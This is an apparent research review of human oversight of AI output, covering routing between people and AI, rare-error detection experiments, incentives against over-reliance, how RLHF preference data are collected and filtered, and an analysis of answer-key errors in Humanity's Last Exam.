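Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the AI had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. The majority's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but its accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In the set of questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers, which leads to over-reliance.

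### What routing needs

Items on which people and the AI are both right or both wrong make no difference to routing. Compared with using the AI alone, the change in accuracy is

share of items sent to people that only people get right − share sent to people that only the AI gets right.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, which means that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%. To be as accurate as the AI alone, a router had to be more than three times as likely to give people a question that only they got right as one that only the AI got right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the shares were 12.7% and 15.5%, so a ratio of 1.2 would have been enough.

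A router might send people 60% of the items that only they get right and 20% of those that only the AI gets right. It would gain 4.5 points on the items from Shi and colleagues but lose 0.2 points on the questions from Xu and colleagues.

The AI's large lead is therefore one reason the DeepMind result did not carry over to the wider range of questions. The AI led by 19 points on those questions, compared with seven in the DeepMind study. A more important reason is that people outscored the AI on low-confidence sentences in the DeepMind study, by 71.3% to 60.5%, but not on the 122 low-confidence questions in the later study, where the majority of raters scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. Many of those questions were hard for both people and the AI.

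The AI's lead cannot fully explain why routing fails, though, because routing also failed in the study by Shi and colleagues, where the lead was less than three points. The main obstacle in that study was finding the right items to route. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but a router cannot use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but did not reliably make them better at identifying errors.

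The DeepMind checker may have had an advantage because it did one kind of task and searched the web again on each of its 50 runs. Its verdicts probably varied more when sources were scarce or contradictory, which would have lowered its confidence on the sentences that needed a person's judgement.

Even with this confidence measure, the router in the DeepMind study missed about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors, because they were on high-confidence sentences that it never sent to anyone. A router needs some other signal to catch such errors.

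The kind of question may matter. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on facts they could find with a single search and on conversations in which an AI used social manipulation, for example to get someone's email address. AI did better than people on chains of several facts and on technical threats such as suspicious links.

Shi and colleagues gave patterns like these to another AI model as instructions for routing. This routing scored about one point lower than using the AI alone, averaged across their eight datasets. It gained about five points on the tests for lying but lost about seven on the questions about different cultures. They also trained routers on the internal workings of a smaller model, but none of these worked consistently either.

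A company that is considering routing should therefore test it on its own items. People and the AI should both judge a set of items with known answers, without seeing each other's work. The company can then count how often only one of them is right, choose a routing rule using part of the data and test it on the rest. Xu and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a gain the size of DeepMind's would take about 1,500 items. The company would also have to repeat the test as its raters gain experience and its AI improves, since either can change which items people judge better than the AI.

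## Experiments on attention when AI errors are rare

Without routing, checkers see mostly correct answers, and their attention may slip as errors become rare. The best evidence for this comes from psychology experiments in which people look for things that are rarely there. People also missed many errors in experiments with AI output, but those errors were fairly common.

### Rare targets in visual search

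In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

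The effect is hard to get rid of. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only method that helped was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and giving people feedback on them, but it also led to more false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews other failed attempts to reduce the effect. For example, showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at made no difference. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target eliminated the effect, but it came back when they then had to say whether that item was a target. A checker asked to name the weakest claim in an AI answer might likewise pick the false one and still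 approve it.

People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because their minds wander. After a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider mind wandering the main cause (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

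Becker and colleagues tested whether planting extra targets, much like seeding errors, helps people find the real ones. Students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, which raised the share with a target to 25%. After each added display, the students saw where the T was. With the added displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed rare.

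However, in a second experiment, where students looked for either a T or an O, planting only one of the letters made students better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. Students did not search more of the display, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers planted most often.

In a fourth experiment, some students got no feedback. They still found more of the target that the researchers planted often, but only students with feedback improved on the other target. Students without feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets and never learned that they had missed them.

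The results support a worry from the theory of seeded errors, that checkers learn to look for whatever errors the company plants. But letters are much simpler than mistakes in a legal summary. Becker and colleagues think planting many kinds of weapon might help people find weapons in general, but their experiments did not test this.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports already plant targets in real work. Threat image projection software adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to some scans of passengers' bags. When screeners spot one, they learn immediately that it was fake. The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection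 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

There is some evidence that this improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and outsiders cannot easily check because the performance data are classified.

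An individual screener's detection rate is hard to measure from a small number of projected threats. Someone who catches 88% of them in the long run still has about a 7% chance of catching 19 or fewer out of 25. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results over time and using a large, representative library of threats. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some American airports had not sent their results to the national database as required, which limited the use of those results in training. The US Transportation Security Administration issued new procedures in 2016.

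Projected images can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for images with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

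### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied whether people also pay less attention when their AI is better. He had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés. Some worked alone, and others got recommendations from an AI whose quality varied at random. Collins (2024) reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which a résumé does not show directly, and that one group read that the AI's recommendations had been correct in about 85% of cases, while another read 75%.

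Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés, and more often simply chose the candidate it recommended. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the weaker AI, who learned to work with it and improved. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Collins objects that the better AI would have done much better without the recruiters.

| Advice | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
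|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The recruiters' figures are Collins's interpretation of the paper's statistical results. In these figures, the two groups with AI differed by only one percentage point, while recruiters with the better AI scored more than ten points below the AI itself. They must therefore have overturned at least an eighth of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. By this measure, they deferred to the AI too little. Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

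A company should therefore compare the checked output with the AI's unchecked output before it tries to make checkers more attentive. One response to the contracting paradox is to choose a weaker AI so that people stay alert. This makes sense only if people and the weaker AI together do better than the stronger AI alone, or if people need to stay able to take over.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the two AI conditions were similar and the result was barely significant. Collins is more optimistic about the effects on time and effort. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. For example, the better one was said to have made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes". If the wording made recruiters less careful, a company could keep its better AI and describe it less enthusiastically.

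### Paying people to think for themselves

Accepting AI advice takes no effort, so it can pay to accept it even when one's own judgement is better. *When Thinking Pays Off* expresses this as a formula. Someone who would be right with probability H accepts advice that is right with probability A whenever

A ≥ H − λ / (γ + β),

where λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes a penny's worth of effort. Someone who would be right 80% of the time then accepts any advice that is right at least 63% of the time. A bonus of λ/H for each correct answer that people work out themselves, here 1.25 pence, removes the bias.

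The researchers tested two such bonuses with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Everyone could earn up to £1.80.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only if the AI's confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
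| Extra for solving it yourself | – | 3p | 6p |
| AI answers accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced people's reliance on the AI, but it is less clear that either improved their accuracy. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for the differences in overall accuracy, which are hard to reconcile with groups of 60 people. With groups that size, a difference would have to exceed a third of a standard deviation to be significant at the 0.05 level in an ordinary test. The gain from the targeted bonus was only about a tenth of a standard deviation overall, and a quarter on images where people outperform the AI.

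The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with this bonus and 16.3 with no bonus. The bonus may therefore suit companies that care more about the accuracy of each answer than about output per hour.

Paying the bonus on every image backfired. To collect the extra 3 pence, some participants chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. The rate of self-solved answers that matched the AI's was 45.4% with this bonus and 17.3% with none. Some of these matches must be honest, since people who solve more images themselves will agree with the AI more often. But some participants said they had copied the AI's answer for the money. A company that pays checkers for independent judgements after showing them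 the AI's answer can expect some of them to copy it too.

### Errors planted in AI output

People miss many errors when they check other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only a little.

Experts checking an AI's ratings did slightly better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The experts then saw an AI's score and explanation for each criterion and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points, and they analysed the 26 changed scores that the video clearly showed to be wrong. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not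 mention planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, where the AI appeared to give the worst possible score instead of the best, or the reverse. They had already rated every video themselves, so they could compare the AI's score with their own.

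A false-alarm rate of 10% becomes a serious problem when errors are rare. If the experts performed the same way with an AI that got 1% of its scores wrong, they would catch four or five of the ten errors in 1,000 scores and raise 99 false alarms. Somebody would have to review more than 100 objections to find those four or five errors.

After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised their own ratings for only 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognise a bad AI output without acting on it. But an expert who rejects the AI's score usually has no reason to change their own.

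Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined where checking goes wrong. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test because of a defect in another two, and passed the test despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

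They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Most of the misses did not come from a complete lack of checking.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following all these steps. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero.

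People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least within the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on defects they fixed, although some of that time presumably went into fixing them.

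Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is at most weak evidence that a single good result can restore people's trust.

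### Making people think before they accept

An interface can also require people to reason about AI output before they approve it, a step designers call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields like aviation and medicine. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People tended to find the most effective steps frustrating.

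Ghosh and colleagues tried this with AI plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show before or alongside their work. In their experiment, 214 people did writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

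The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises was no better, and may have been worse. But people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that asked its checkers which exercise to use would probably pick the less effective one.

Questions about assumptions might also help people who check code. In 25 of the 71 cases in the coding study, participants did extra checks but never examined a risk specific to the task. Asking them what the agent had assumed about refunds could have pointed them to such a risk. But nobody has shown that this works for code, or that people keep answering such questions carefully after seeing them hundreds of times.

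### How rare the errors really were

None of the experiments with AI output tested an AI that was almost always right.

| Experiment | Share of items with a target or error | Work per person |
|---|---|---|
| Letter search | 10%, or 25% with planted targets | A few hundred displays |
| Recruiters | 25% or 15% | 44 résumés |
| Bonuses for images | At least a third | Five minutes |
| Teaching videos | At least 28% | 120 AI scores |
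| Coding agent | Two-thirds | Six tasks |

The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss an even larger share of errors if only 1% of the output were wrong. But these experiments cannot show how much larger, and they were too short to show what happens after months of checking. People might get bored, or learn which mistakes their AI tends to make.

The results also depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task, so a different set of tasks could easily have changed the overall figure. An AI's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find than any of these defects.

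Taking part in a study also changes how people behave, and not always in the same direction. Participants in the coding study saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. Another had put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This research covers real decisions, but it measures the effect of having less time, not of errors being rare. A company could study rare errors directly by planting a few in its checkers' normal work, as airports do, and randomly assigning teams different error rates for several months.

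## How preference data are collected, and what re-analysis of them finds

In the experiments on attention, researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors people missed. Comparisons of chatbot answers often have no right answer, so much of the evidence about them comes from records of how companies and researchers collected them and from looking for patterns in the existing ratings.

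### How OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the labelling behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, after screening candidates in four ways.

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags.
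- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, with the same 75% target.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of 6 out of 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many of them.

The cut-offs were flexible, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement.

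For each prompt, a rater read between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts, and then ranked them all. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. This is an efficient way to collect data, but comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed each prompt's comparisons as a group.

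While raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. In borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Researchers also answered raters' questions about unclear cases in a shared chat room.

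These instructions probably affected the finished model. OpenAI had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same sources without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers therefore did not visibly increase their agreement with each other, although the two groups may have judged different answers.

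An agreement rate of 72.6% could arise because every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time, or because raters all agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. In the first case, a majority of three raters would be right about 93% of the time. In the second, extra raters would add no information on more than half of the pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most pairs, so its data could not show which explanation was right for those pairs.

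To check whether the reward model had learned only individual tastes, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out raters. So the models mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. But all of these raters had passed the same screening and were not a cross-section of users. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the language model with these raters' preferences and their own.

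### What newer records show

More recent projects describe stricter checks. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with university degrees and near-perfect approval ratings on Prolific. Fifty people took a qualifying test of ten easy comparisons, with a pass mark of nine, and 16 joined the final group at $16 an hour. Four people judged each pair so that the researchers could measure how much they disagreed.

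*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger dataset whose raters first completed a training phase with attention tests. They had to explain every choice in writing during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. The organisers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed the checks. Some had pasted in the same explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them.

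Raters still often disagree, even when they are selected more strictly. In *HREF*, each rater agreed with the others only 67% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. This may be because models' answers are now closer in quality, which would make it harder to choose between them.

Some projects discard disputed items. A small group of PhD students produced the comparisons for *Omni-Reward* (2025), using written criteria for each one. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the raters could not agree on a winner. The remaining data are cleaner, but they don't show later users how often people disagreed.

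### Three roles for a rater

Whether disagreement among raters is a fault depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. In the second, evidence, raters know something the designers do not, about facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, raters are entitled to decide because they represent the public.

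Suppose ten raters judge a chatbot's answer and split seven to three.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | What the split means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Compare it with the designers' answers | Some raters misread the policy, and the designers can overrule them |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | The seven are probably right |
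| Evidence about a community | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | About 30% of the community may object, and the data should keep that figure |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | The seven win, if majority rule is the fair way to decide |

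Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline was closer to evidence, because Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove people for disagreeing, although it banned a few for very poor work.

Both companies mixed the roles to some extent. OpenAI asked candidates what they knew about different cultural groups, which treats them as a source of evidence. Anthropic ran a chat channel for hard cases, which brought the company's own views back in. OpenAI also asked raters whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use. Some raters may have guessed at company policy while others used their own values or imagined what the public would think. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why agreement is often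 low.

The authority role is the hardest to put into practice. One objection is that raters cannot have authority over a company that hires and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. But an agency usually has legal protection that a contractor lacks, so a company would have to bind itself in a comparable way. Otherwise it could quietly screen out everyone who disagreed with its staff and then say that the public had decided.

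Coyne recommends having people in different roles answer different questions. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, experts can judge a medicine's dosage, and a representative group can decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. This costs more than using a single pipeline. It also leaves open how to weigh the results when, for example, many people find the most accurate answer offensive.

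### Do raters have settled preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rater's answer often does not reflect a stable judgement, although all of these roles assume that it does. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had apparently answered without having an opinion.

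The researchers propose four tests of whether a preference is real. A rater should give similar answers when

- the same item comes up again later,
- the same question appears in different words,
- the two answers swap places on the screen, and
- different items involve the same underlying value.

A rater can pass all four and still measure the wrong thing. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both are consistent, but they are judging different qualities.

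Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When one person in PRISM had rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The two percentages seem inconsistent unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs.

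In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical both times. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
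| A real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The table leaves out everyone who was consistent, so these figures do not show that 57% of preference data is meaningless. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. They put the greeting in the first row because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But if the rater saw the greeting beside different rival answers each time, the comparison might explain some of the change.

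The PluriHarms researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three meant the same thing. On those three, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In another of the three pairs, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one says that the person will not exploit the weaknesses, and only the other asks for detailed steps. A careful rater could reasonably score them differently.

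### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, although the paper's abstract describes the full gap as the shift that filtering causes.

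Some verdicts would change whichever raters the researchers removed. If nine people split five to four and a company keeps five of them at random, the majority flips 36% of the time. Chance cannot easily explain why consistent raters gave higher scores, but the way they used the scale might. Someone who gives 100 to almost every dangerous request has far less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. The result therefore shows that verdicts can depend heavily on which raters a company keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

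Inattention alone does not seem to explain these raters' inconsistency, which persisted among those who passed attention checks. It also depended on the wording and the type of content. Recording how raters read may help to separate carelessness from indecision without asking them the same question twice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who reread the text were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree. The second group was apparently trying but could not decide.

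### The case for keeping noisy raters

Random answers tend to weaken a measured preference rather than reverse it. If 80 careful raters prefer answer A by 70% to 30% and 20 others click at random, the overall result is still 66% for A. A company that removes the random clickers also loses any real judgements they made. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common answer of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, while leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help.

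Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They cite work suggesting that models which learn from disagreement may even outperform models trained on cleaner labels. They also point out that removing raters can help if those raters ignored the instructions or are the wrong people for the task, but that it doesn't fix other causes of bad labels. The organiser needs to rewrite vague instructions, add context to items that lack necessary information or else drop them, and better define questions whose answers depend on personal values. Managers who treat all disagreement as error sometimes reject the work and refuse to pay, which punishes raters for the organiser's mistake.

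Trying to increase agreement between coders can make data less valid. One interviewee's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and could not agree on how to count interrupted exchanges. Coding longer passages made agreement easier, but three references to the same stereotype then counted as one. The data no longer reflected repetition, which increases the effect on listeners.

Filters can also remove minority views, most obviously when a company drops people for disagreeing with the majority. A consistency filter compares raters only with themselves, so a consistent dissenter passes, but it still distorts the result if people with one view tend to be less consistent. Suppose 45 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful and 55 call it acceptable. If the filter removes a fifth of the first group and two-fifths of the second, the majority changes from "acceptable" to "harmful", by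 36 to 33.

In PluriHarms, demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This is some evidence that the filter would not remove particular social groups, but it would remove more of the people who gave lower harm ratings. A company can check for this by comparing the views of the raters it removes with the views of those it keeps, and by reporting results with and without the filter.

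*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a rater who gave a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items and very rarely added a second. Much of this rater's apparent disagreement came from missing labels. The researchers could not tell how much also came from the choice of items, so they had no clearly correct agreement figure, whether they kept the rater or not.

### Users as raters

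Companies can also collect preferences from the people who use their chatbots. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, but they have little reason to choose carefully. The company also cannot insert gold questions to check their choices, because users write the prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones will pick each about half the time. In their model, the probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

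1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and someone with an η of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

Over 50 comparisons, the attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. A rule that keeps anyone with at least 31 such choices would keep about 6% of random clickers and exclude about 2% of fully attentive users. With only five or ten comparisons per person, the two groups' counts would overlap much more.

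The company has to estimate μ separately, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly guessing with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. They then use the same kind of alternating calculation as Dawid and Skene to estimate how attentive users are.

The method was tested with 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points in four tests.

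The gap in quality between the two models also matters. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not help because attentive and careless users looked alike. A very large gap makes careless users easy to spot, but the weaker answers may be too poor to be much use for training. It also means sometimes giving real users worse answers, a drawback the simulation does not include.

The simulated users all shared one standard of quality, so the test could not show how the method handles people with unusual tastes. If the stronger model writes longer answers, users who prefer short ones may carefully choose the weaker model most of the time. The formula has no value of η for such people, so the method would treat them as random clickers and discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the stronger model's advantage varies between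 users. Either might help, but the company would have to find the right groups first.

### What the records leave out

Repeating these analyses requires data that show which rater gave each answer and include some items that the same person rated twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the necessary repeats, rewordings or dates. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 measuring whether raters agreed with their own earlier answers, and one of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever measured this.

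Kunilovskaya and colleagues reviewed 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers frequently report how they recruited raters and how much data was labelled. They often leave out the raters' training, pay, language skills and social background, as well as how often raters agreed and how disagreements were settled. Reporting has improved over the period, but the gaps are especially common in studies that use people to evaluate models.

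That review covers published research and leaves out companies' internal work. The newer projects described here are research datasets and tests, not the training of a leading commercial chatbot. Coyne finds that technical reports on RLHF often give only partial reasons for the choices made, or none. Outsiders would need a company's instructions, its rules for removing raters and the raters' unfiltered answers to tell whether a chatbot's caution on some topic comes from most raters, from a few who passed a filter, or from the people who wrote the guidelines.

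## An audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a rare case in which outsiders can examine both an incentive and the data it produced. It is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety built it from the submissions of nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers rewarded experts for questions that AI models got wrong and published their rules. Other researchers have since checked many of the answers.

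Each item works like a gold question for testing a model instead of a rater, so its recorded answer, or key, has to be right.

### The prize and the filter

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions. The organisers chose the winners, paying $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

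A contributor had to supply a question, its answer and a detailed solution. The submission system then tested the question on leading models of the time. Text-only questions went to six models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer advanced only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could still advance if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

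This filter kept easy questions out. But it counted any answer that differed from the key as a failure, so when the key was wrong, correct answers counted as failures too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts write 1,000 questions and give 100 of them the wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 900 sound questions, so the other 180 advance. If the models never make the same mistake as the question's author, all 100 questions with wrong keys advance too. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 10% before the filter to about 36% after it (100 out of 280).

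In general, if a share w of the keys is wrong and the models solve a share a of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a)).

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

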